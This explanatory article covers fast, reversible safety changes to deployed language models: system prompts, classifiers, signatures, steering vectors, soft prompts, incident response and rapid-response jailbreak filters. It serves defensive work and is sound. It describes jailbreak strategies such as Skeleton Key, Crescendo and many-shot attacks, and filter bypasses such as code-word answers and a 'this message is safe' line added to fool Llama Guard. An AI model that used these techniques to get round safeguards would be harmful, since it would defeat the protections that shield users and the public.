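# Fast, reversible changes to deployed AI models: responding to jailbreaks and changed rules

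## What can be changed in a running AI system without retraining it

A large language model produces text one fragment at a time. Each fragment depends mostly on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. The developer has usually frozen the weights by the time the public can use the model, but problems keep appearing after release. For example, someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, or a legislature bans a kind of answer that was legal when the model was released.

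Training a new version is a slow way to respond to a jailbreak or a changed rule. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues write in *Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025) that vendors often release major versions only once or twice a year. So developers change what surrounds the weights instead, such as the model's instructions or the filters on its traffic. Such a change is called an inference-time adjustment (inference means running a trained model). It alters the deployed model's behavior without changing the original weights, and the developer can switch it off again.

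Filters can have a very large effect on what users can do with a model. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, open only to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, open to everyone but with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 built working attacks from known flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, and an older model, Opus 4.8, did so in 8.8%. A Fable 5 user should get something close to the lower figure, because Fable's filters pass such requests to Opus 4.8. (Anthropic inferred this from the filters firing across all its cybersecurity tests, and it doesn't apply to users who have found a way round the filters.) Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and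 Mythos 5.1.

### Following one request

When a user asks a chat assistant to look for security holes in a program, the service checks the account before any model processes the question. At this point the developer can bar the user, cap the number of messages per hour, or switch off a feature such as web browsing or running code. Feature switches are crude, but unlike all the later controls, they can't be defeated by clever wording, because the capability is absent.

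Next, the service assembles the model's input, which includes more than the user's question. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what went into the chatbot in its search engine: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a "metaprompt", which most developers now call the system prompt. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Developers can change it by editing text. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Around the model's launch, Anthropic updated the system prompt on its own Claude.ai site, which it says largely dealt with the problem, and left the fix in training to later releases. The update did not cover businesses that reach the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software,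 because they write their own system prompts. System prompts also can't guarantee that the model complies, since instructions only make some answers more likely and others less.

Filters do more of the enforcement. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Only traffic the probe flags goes on to a larger classifier, a language model that takes more compute to run. The filter then combines the two results to determine whether to block the conversation.

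Every such filter makes mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

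A developer can change a classifier's threshold almost at once, but teaching it a new distinction takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and verified that it still caught dangerous material. This took several weeks and, in Anthropic's testing, cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. The company took less time, under three weeks, with a cybersecurity classifier that June, when it had a specific reported bypass to close and the model was offline.

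*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco uses signatures, which are rules that match patterns in text, against jailbreaks. Analysts write them with a tool that security teams built to identify malware. Signatures suit jailbreaks that rely on a fixed template, and they require no retraining. Swanda and colleagues acknowledge that pattern matching alone can't catch every phrasing of an attack, so Cisco uses signatures as the first layer and adds the same attacks to the training data for its classifiers.

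When a filter fired, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject, or send the user to ordinary search results. Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to a less capable fallback model and notify the user of the switch, so the user may see only a slightly weaker answer. In Anthropic's API, a blocked request fails by default and returns a category of refusal. The customer's programmers must opt in to a fallback or build one, and without it the same classifier decision can look like an outage to users.

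### Changes inside the computation

If the request gets through, the main model converts the text into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A soft prompt is a short sequence of extra vectors placed in front of the user's input. These vectors don't correspond to words; a training procedure finds them while the model's own weights stay frozen. Arif and colleagues used 50 such vectors, which added 0.003% to the number of parameters in Llama-2-7B.

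An adapter goes deeper. It is a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches within the model's layers and can detach later; the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a compact correction to the layers' calculations. A related method, prefix-tuning, inserts trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Arif and colleagues see a trade-off here. Adapters and prefixes can change behaviour more because they act on the model's internal representations, but they need wiring specific to each architecture, while a vendor can send out a soft prompt as a small file. (The portability has limits, since the vectors must have the same length as the receiving model's own.)

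A steering vector is a direction added to the model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Developers commonly find one by averaging the model's activations over texts that display the behaviour and over texts that don't, then taking the difference between the two averages. Public evidence of steering vectors in commercial products is limited. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, preserved a passage from the original Fable 5 system card in which Anthropic planned to use methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the family that includes adapters) to limit the model's help with building rival AI systems. Within two days the company revised the card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

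The last step is decoding. The model outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and separate code picks one. Rules in that code can forbid particular fragments, make the choice less random, or stop the answer at a set length. These rules are easy to set but rather weak as safeguards, because a model that can't use one word can usually express the same thing with another. After decoding, an output classifier may check the answer before or while the user sees it.

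The table compares these methods. Its times are rough and, except for the classifier figures, apply only if the developer has already built the mechanism.

| Adjustment | What it alters | Who can alter it | Time needed | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions in the model's input | The developer; business customers in their own products | Minutes to edit, longer to test | Restore the earlier text |
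| Signature | Which text patterns the filter blocks | The developer or a security vendor | The time to write and validate one rule | Delete the rule |
| Safety classifier | Which requests and answers get through | The developer, or any company that puts its own filter in front of a model | Moments for a threshold; Anthropic needed several weeks for a retrained biology classifier | Reload the earlier classifier or threshold |
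| Fallback routing | Which model answers | The developer; API customers where the developer allows it | Minutes, if the second model is already running | Send requests to the main model again |
| Decoding rules | The choice among possible next fragments | Whoever runs the model; API customers for some settings | Minutes | Reset the values |
| Soft prompt | Trained vectors ahead of the user's input | Whoever runs the model and can feed it vectors directly | A small training run, then tests | Stop adding the vectors |
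| Steering vector | Activations in one or more layers | Whoever runs the model | A short computation, then tests of its strength | Set its strength to zero |
| Adapter | Extra weights within the layers | Whoever runs the model; some developers let customers train one | A training run, then tests | Detach it, or reload the original weights if someone has merged the two |
| Feature switch | Access to tools, uploads, memory or long chats | The developer; sometimes a customer's administrator | Minutes | Turn the feature back on |

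### How retraining differs

Several of these methods involve training a classifier, an adapter or 50 vectors, but they leave the main model's weights unchanged. Retraining, including the lighter version known as fine-tuning, changes those weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours. Training meant to stop one kind of harmful answer may therefore shift answers on unrelated subjects, so the developer has to test the whole model again. Arif and colleagues write that retraining requires large amounts of computing, careful data collection and long validation. The developer also cannot remove a single unwanted lesson afterwards, and reloading the older weights discards everything else the new version learned.

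Retraining has an advantage over filters, though, because the change is in the weights and is copied along with them. External safeguards work only on requests that pass through them. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, limits its proposals to models that a developer hosts and controls, because the restrictions are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the weights. Theft also puts the weights outside the developer's control. Anthropic considers that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights.

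### What "reversible" means

These changes are reversible only in the sense that removing one returns the system to its earlier configuration, with the same weights, prompt and filters, and therefore the same probability of any given answer. The wording may still vary, since decoding usually involves some chance. Returning a deployed system to an earlier version or configuration is called a rollback, and it is possible only if someone has kept the earlier version. Cisco's platform keeps its released versions unaltered so that a rollback has a predictable result.

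None of these changes affects answers that users already have or actions that the system has already taken. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of instructions for designing a new pathogen, which they want a filter to block automatically because the potential damage is done once the text reaches a user. They put the theft of model weights in the same category.

The problem grows when the model is an agent, acting through tools over many steps. In ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's launch tests, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. That is an excellent catch rate, and many of the early turns may have been harmless reading and set-up. On a live network, however, tightening the filter the next morning would not undo anything the model had done before it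 was flagged.

Some effects of a problem remain after the model or its instructions are changed, and these need separate clean-up. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several tasks separate from rolling back the model version, including revoking leaked credentials, quarantining poisoned documents and deleting unsafe stored memories. Even in an ordinary chat, if the model's input includes the recent conversation, as it did in Bing, answers written under the old instructions remain in that input after the developer changes them.

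A needless block is easier to put right than a dangerous answer, since the user can ask again once the filter has improved. This is a fair argument for erring towards caution in an emergency, but not a decisive one, because delay can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could lead to deaths.

### From detection to review

Computer security teams had a routine for handling incidents long before language models. The US standards institute NIST divides it into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident work. *Deployment Corrections* is an early statement of this approach for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) still maps its steps onto the NIST lifecycle. For a jailbreak in a live system, the routine has seven steps: detect,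 confirm, contain, build a fix, test it, release it, and review what happened. The exposure window, the time from the first misuse of a weakness until its fix reaches all users, spans the first six steps and often starts before anyone at the company has noticed the misuse.

Developers detect attacks through their own monitoring, user reports, outside researchers and sometimes newspapers. Cisco's system also collects new research papers and security bulletins every night. It then ranks each threat by a weighted average that gives the targeted model and the ease of carrying out the attack half as much weight as the priority of the attack technique and the credibility of the source.

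Someone must then confirm that the attack works and judge how serious it is. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks they unlock, how much effort they require, and how easily others could find them. The number of tasks matters a good deal because a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one may yield only one forbidden answer.

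Before developers properly fix a problem, they can contain it with measures that may be much blunter than the fix. O'Brien and colleagues call these measures deployment corrections. The mildest are blocking particular users or restricting access to an approved list. Developers can also limit how often people use the model, restrict its capabilities (by filtering outputs, shortening the text it can take in, or limiting how far it acts on its own), or prohibit high-stakes uses. The most severe measure is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power or destroying the model. Developers can combine these measures. In one of their examples, a company holds an emergency meeting after evidence emerges that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. Safety-critical customers keep access, and everyone else gets the previous generation of the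 model until the company has fixed the vulnerability.

The list goes beyond inference-time adjustments. It includes fine-tuning a capability away, which changes the weights, and destroying a model, which is irreversible. A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats most of the list and adds that the measures need continuous logging and thresholds set in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes similar measures, in which providers revoke API access, restrict what agents can do, or roll back to model versions known to be safe.

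O'Brien and colleagues propose a procedure, and their detailed scenarios are invented, so the report can't show how well the procedure works under pressure. But it plausibly suggests that developers may hesitate to withdraw a model that runs inside thousands of products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on either. The report recommends agreeing with customers beforehand on a fallback, whether an older model, conventional software or human staff.

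Whether a person or an automatic system triggers a change also needs to be decided early. The report favours automatic triggers where the threat is well defined and harm would occur before a person could decide, and manual triggers for anything unforeseen. *AIR* (2026) takes automation further for agents by building detection, containment, recovery and the prevention of repeat incidents into the agent's operating loop.

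Once the danger is contained, the developer can build a narrower fix and test whether it stops the attack without also blocking ordinary work. Cisco checks each new signature against a stored collection of prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones. It also tries new detectors in shadow mode, running them on live traffic and recording their decisions without acting on them. The developer then usually releases the fix in stages, with the old version ready to restore. In the review, the developer examines why earlier testing missed the weakness, adds the attack to future tests, and decides when to lift the emergency restrictions.

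### The Bing Chat limit of February 2023

Microsoft went through a simple version of this cycle within weeks of launching Bing Chat. Researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to become "emotional", reveal internal information, or get confused, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). In *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early users, Microsoft attributed these problems to very long chats, which could confuse the underlying model. On February 17, without changing the model, it limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the earlier conversation was cleared.

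Microsoft used its own traffic data to argue that the session cap would disrupt few users. It said the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates the cap's effect, because 50 messages is about 25 turns and the cap also cut off chats that ran from 6 to 24 turns. The notice also gave no measurement of how much the shorter chats reduced the strange replies.

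Microsoft loosened the cap as easily as it had imposed it. It first raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 chats per day, according to company comments quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By March 25 the limits were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). In April Microsoft still listed the turn limit as a safeguard, now against "conversational drift", and said it was evaluating additional approaches.

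## Experiments with filters that learn from a few observed jailbreaks

Microsoft could limit the length of Bing chats quickly because the cap applied to every long conversation, regardless of content. A filter that blocks one kind of attack and leaves other traffic alone takes more work, because the developer has to teach it to recognize the attack, often from a handful of examples. Many filters never get such an update. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on evolving attacks and filters together, describes six well-known safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, as static after deployment.

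Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed updating the filter each time a new attack appears. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and a decade of research on a similar problem in image recognition had made little progress. So the researchers asked how much a developer could achieve by watching for new jailbreaks and blocking a whole class of them after seeing one or a few, instead of looking for an unbeatable filter.

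### How RapidResponseBench works

To measure this, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, around six known attack strategies. Cipher encodes the harmful request, ReNeLLM hides it in a task such as completing a Python script, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite it until the target complies. In Skeleton Key, the attacker tells the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. Crescendo works towards the forbidden topic over several turns. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

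Each strategy also has a variant that the defence never sees in training. For example, the Cipher attacks in training use a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, while the variant uses Morse code. The researchers ran the attacks on 100 harmful requests to get training examples, on another 100 to test the same strategies, and on a third 100 to test the variants. The three sets don't overlap, so a filter can't do well by memorising forbidden topics. The researchers also measured how often each defence led to refusals of ordinary queries, using WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT queries whose compilers had removed inappropriate content.

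RapidResponseBench assumes that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, but not while the model is still writing it. In the experiment, a large Llama model identified the successful jailbreaks, and the researchers treated its verdicts as correct. The benchmark therefore starts after detection and confirmation, the first two steps of the incident routine, so it can't measure how long an attack would go unnoticed.

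### Turning one example into a thousand

One observed jailbreak is not enough to train a classifier, so Peng and colleagues use proliferation, in which a language model writes many variations on the observed attack. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to summarise the strategy in an example jailbreak, then write a new prompt applying that strategy to a different harmful request. They did this 1,000 times for each strategy. To stop the model from refusing, they wrote the beginning of its reply.

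Many of the generated attacks were poor. One prompt meant to extract bomb-making instructions instead asked how to build a device to warn the community in an emergency. But the large number of attacks made up for much of their poor quality. The researchers compared five defences, all of which used both the generated and the observed attacks.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How it did |
|---|---|---|
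| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks and spare known harmless prompts | Cut attack success more than 15-fold on the same strategies after one example of each, but did much worse on the variants |
| Embedding | A simple statistical classifier sorts prompts by numerical summaries of their meaning | Also did much worse on the variants |
| Guard few-shot | The safety classifier reads the five most similar known attacks before it judges a request | Lost less of its effect on the variants |
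| Defense prompt | A language model writes a reminder, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on the variants, and gained little from proliferation |
| Guard fine-tuning | The developer trains the safety classifier further on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Made the largest cuts on both tests, with the smallest rise in refusals |

The classifier in the strongest defence was Llama-Guard-2-8B, a model that reads the user's input before the main model does. The researchers trained it on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, nearly all generated, and an equal number of harmless WildChat prompts. They used LoRA, so the update is a small adapter on the filter. They then reset the blocking threshold so that the system refused as many requests in the training data as it had before. This makes the comparison fairer, because any filter can catch more attacks by blocking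 more requests overall.

### What one example achieved

After seeing one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the variants. Peng and colleagues express these reductions as factors of more than 240 and more than 15. If 1,000 attacks would have succeeded before the update, about 4 would still succeed afterwards, or about 64 if the attackers had switched to the variants. The reduction on the variants is still large, but a modest change of disguise let many times more attacks through.

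Proliferation accounts for much of the effect. The fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks across both tests without any generated attacks, and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variations also helped. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though the improvement wasn't steady. This helps a developer who needs to respond quickly, because generating more text is much easier than collecting more observed attacks.

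All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system, by a margin that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. They caution that their best result, the classifier's low refusal rate, may partly reflect the fact that it was both trained and tested on WildChat prompts. A company that trains a filter on its own users' traffic would have a similar advantage, but one that sells a filter to many different businesses might not.

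The filter protected GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are all old by now, and the main results are averages over the three. The filter is also a language model, so attackers can trick it too. Many-shot jailbreaking failed at first because Llama Guard caught every attempt, so the researchers added a sentence to each message saying that the message was safe, and this got attempts past the filter. They chose these tricks and variants in advance, but a real attacker would keep adjusting to the updated filter (see "What a fast patch cannot fix").

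### From a changed rule to a new classifier

Proliferation needs an attack to copy, but when a company forbids something new, it may have only a written rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a filter from such rules. The "constitution" is a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemistry version, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted kinds are as important as the forbidden ones because they teach the classifier what not to block.

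A changed rule becomes a changed filter in several steps:

1. Staff edit the list of permitted and forbidden content.
2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests across all the categories, then writes answers to them.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and wrap it in known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
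4. Staff train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text to keep false positives down.
5. They set the blocking thresholds, trading missed attacks against refusals.

After each fragment of text, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. Users can therefore read a reply as the model writes it instead of waiting for a final check. Developers can add a newly discovered jailbreak at the third step of the same process, as one more way to disguise the training data.

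Sharma and colleagues first built a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new classifiers on a separate list of rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests with disguises that were not in the new classifiers' training data, jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, although the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

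The better-known result from the same work came from testing the earlier filter. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a bug that released up to 128 more fragments of text after the classifier had triggered. However, this filter refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to use. The usable version had only automated tests.

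### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely closed that gap by testing a single system on both human attacks and live traffic. They first found two ways around the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through an innocent-looking document, such as the functions in a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that a classifier reading only the answer found nothing wrong.

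Such disguises worsen the answers an attacker gets. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still treated the weakness as serious, because the size of the loss varied so much that someone would probably find a disguise that worsened the answers less.

They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To offset this, they put a small classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the large one, and then replaced the small classifier with a probe, as in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. The probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For exchanges that reach the large classifier, the final version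 averages the probe's score and the large classifier's score with nearly equal weights.

The table shows the results. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
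| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final version needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier needed roughly as much as Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, the final version would add a little under 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, which is little enough to check every message.

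The final version from Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of live requests, about a third fewer than the 0.073% refused by their own rebuilt version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger, at nearly eightfold. The version without the probe refused slightly fewer requests than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging, but the counts are so small that it is hard to tell whether the final version is better than the one before it. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, but none that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. If the final version were as vulnerable as the previous one, attackers would have found about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in the same number of attempts, so finding only one is unremarkable.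 If it were as vulnerable as the older design, they would have found 3.7 on average, so an improvement over that design is more likely. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover one family of subjects. The paper doesn't show how quickly a company can repeat the process for a new rule. Anthropic's later biology classifier for Fable 5, which followed much the same steps, took several weeks.

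### Why a small error rate blocks so many people

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and so does one of 0.5%, but the difference between them matters a great deal when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It then stops 99 of the 100 harmful requests, and it also blocks 0.5% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 50,000. The share of blocked requests that were really harmful is

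$$\frac{99}{99 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

or about one in 500.

Making this filter more sensitive would catch at most one more harmful request. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would let through 45,000 more harmless requests a day, and about one in 50 blocked requests would then be harmful. This is why so much work on filters goes into harmless examples.

Screening in stages eases the problem. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. With 10 million requests a day, that would be 550,000, far too many to block, but users notice nothing unless the second check also flags their request. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, about 5,000 requests a day would be refused, some of them correctly, so the false positives must be somewhat fewer. The drawback is that harmful requests the probe misses never reach the better classifier.

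Rapid response is also harder to start when attacks are rare. A developer most needs to see the jailbreak that got through, but in this example it is among the 9.95 million requests that the filter passed. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check would find it. If that check also wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations, staff would have to read about 50,000 false alarms each day.

### A production system modelled on antivirus software

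Antivirus companies have faced this problem for decades. They can't promise to stop every new piece of malware, so they collect reports of attacks, release a quick rule, and improve the slower detectors afterwards. Swanda and colleagues apply the same method at Cisco, in a system that includes the signatures, nightly collection of reports and ranking of threats described earlier. They presented it in October 2025 at a conference on machine learning for information security. The system has three components.

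The first is threat intelligence. When a report ranks high enough, a language model drafts a summary that explains the attack, gives a worked example and suggests whether a signature would catch it. An analyst checks the draft against the original source and writes the signature. Analysts also add the new technique to a program that applies it to a stored collection of harmful requests, producing training data before many real examples exist. This serves the same purpose as proliferation, but the program applies a technique someone has coded, whereas proliferation uses a language model to imitate one example.

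The data platform combines customers' prompts (with their permission), public datasets and generated attacks. It also records how every current and upcoming version of the filter classifies each prompt. Several language models, human reviewers and the signatures contribute to each label. The labels have to be extremely accurate. If staff wrongly label one harmless prompt in 200 as an attack, they can't use those labels to check whether a filter's false positive rate is below one in 2,000.

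The release platform runs several versions of the filter side by side. A signature can be released faster than a retrained classifier because its effects are predictable and staff can check it quickly against stored prompts, reusing the earlier scores from the unchanged classifiers. A retrained classifier is riskier because it may start blocking something it used to pass and break a customer's product. Staff compare it with the old version, have analysts review it, add signatures to correct its systematic errors, run it in shadow mode and move customers to it gradually. This process takes several days to weeks.

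Swanda and colleagues built this system and run it. They say its use by large organisations has validated its effectiveness, but they give no figures to support this. They also report no detection rates, false positive rates or times from first report to released signature. The design is plausible and their account of what can go wrong in a release is useful, but the paper doesn't show how much sooner Cisco's customers are protected or how much safer they are. Swanda and colleagues leave to future work how to improve protection across different kinds of models and how to handle more reports without overwhelming analysts.

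### Filters that update themselves

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give some of those missing numbers from a different company. The Chinese security firm Sangfor has used their system, SESG, since April 2026 to update its commercial filter, a small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. Each round of updates begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that something is getting past the filter and provide at least 30 examples, compared with the single example in Peng and colleagues' headline result.

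Language models then generate about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. If the problem is a new disguise, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, the system also applies the disguise to harmless requests so that the filter doesn't learn to block all classical Chinese. If the problem is a new topic, the harmless examples cover the same topic. For gambling, they include material that discourages it.

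The deployed filter then judges each new example eight times. SESG keeps every example that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. It trains a fresh classifier on the examples kept from this and all previous rounds, always starting from the same base model so that the training from a failed round does not carry over. SESG deploys the new version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocked requests that were harmful, and 100 is perfect. SESG gives versions that narrowly fail a further stage of training, and gets new data for bad ones.

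A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over after it failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data. It failed because the models that generate the examples were also weak in that language.

Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats, and the update helped in different ways on two of them. The original filter caught only 42.6% of harmful requests about gambling and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. With role-play prompts, the original filter already caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but it also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. The update reduced wrongful blocks to 1.7% and barely changed the catch rate, so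 it mostly helped legitimate users.

Sangfor's staff built the main test sets from the company's own traffic, so the scores are hard to compare with anyone else's, although Ming and colleagues have released the sets. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that it hadn't trained on, and its results on six general safety benchmarks stayed roughly level over the six updates. These results don't show the usual problem feared with repeated patching, that each fix damages an earlier one. But the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, and would have no examples of a slow attack like Crescendo.

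The 16 to 24 hours are also counted from when staff confirm the threat. They exclude the time before anyone noticed it and the company's release review, so the exposure window is longer by an unknown amount. New harmful topics were mostly discovered through customers. SESG also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. This search may find a topic earlier, but it will miss an attacker who needs only a few answers.

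Detection also limited AdaptiveGuard, the rival method that Ming and colleagues tested, which updates a filter with a small LoRA adapter when a prompt looks unusual. It handled new disguises fairly well, scoring 93.6 on classical Chinese, but it scored only 18.8 on what Sangfor classes as misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Those requests looked like ordinary text, so the method never started an update. SESG raised the score on the same topic from 21.6 to 99.0 after staff pointed it out. A company can evidently use the same process to add a political restriction as quickly as it blocks a jailbreak.

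The filter in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) needs no retraining. It keeps a database of known jailbreaks and summaries of attack techniques, and an input check uses language models to compare each request with both. A second check examines the main model's answer. If it catches an attack that the input check missed, the system can add the prompt to the database. When the system started with an empty database and used no outside sources, the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

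After a few examples, the input check caught nearly all attacks built on a fixed template. It did much worse on PAIR and a related method called TAP, which reword each request over repeated attempts. Even the complete system, with its database already filled, caught only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose three older models with weak protection of their own as targets. Their choice may not matter much, since Cunningham and colleagues treat the classifier as the main factor in how robust a guarded system is.

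Delay and cost are bigger obstacles to using the filter on all traffic. The input check averages 6.8 seconds and the output check another 3.6, mostly waiting for an outside model to respond. Running both costs about $0.009 per request, or $90,000 a day for the service with 10 million daily requests. The filter also wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless test prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. If that rate held on live traffic, the filter would block 160,000 harmless requests a day.

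The feedback loop learns only from attacks that the output check recognises. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues looked at jailbreaks that had definitely produced harmful answers. The input check, with its database filled, missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The other 84.1% would not be added to the database, so the filter would remain just as vulnerable to them.

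## Experiments with small changes inside the model

Soft prompts, steering vectors and adapters change how a model answers, whereas a filter only blocks some of its answers. Ideally, such a patch makes the model refuse one kind of request while still helping with all similar requests, without a second model to screen the traffic. Researchers have tested this mainly on small open models, since they need access to a model's internals.

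### Training a prefix of 50 vectors

Arif and colleagues call their use of soft prompts "safety policy patching". They imagine a vendor that has released a model with a known fault and has access to a safer model, such as a later version or another company's model behind an API. The vendor trains a short prefix that makes the faulty model answer more like the safer one, then sends customers the prefix, a 4.71 MB file, instead of a new model of about 13 GB.

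The prefix is tiny because it only has to fit in front of the user's input. Llama-2-7B turns each fragment of text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the model has about 6.7 billion parameters, so 50 vectors add

$$\frac{50 \times 4{,}096}{6.7\ \text{billion}} = \frac{204{,}800}{6.7\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.003\%$$

Call the faulty model $M$, the safer model $M'$ and the prefix $P$. For a prompt $x$, each model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The ideal prefix makes the two sets of probabilities as similar as possible, averaged over many prompts:

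$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot \mid [P; x])\big)\right]$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The vendor often can't calculate it, because an API may return only text and not the probabilities behind it. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate this objective with two rounds of training that need only the safer model's written answers.

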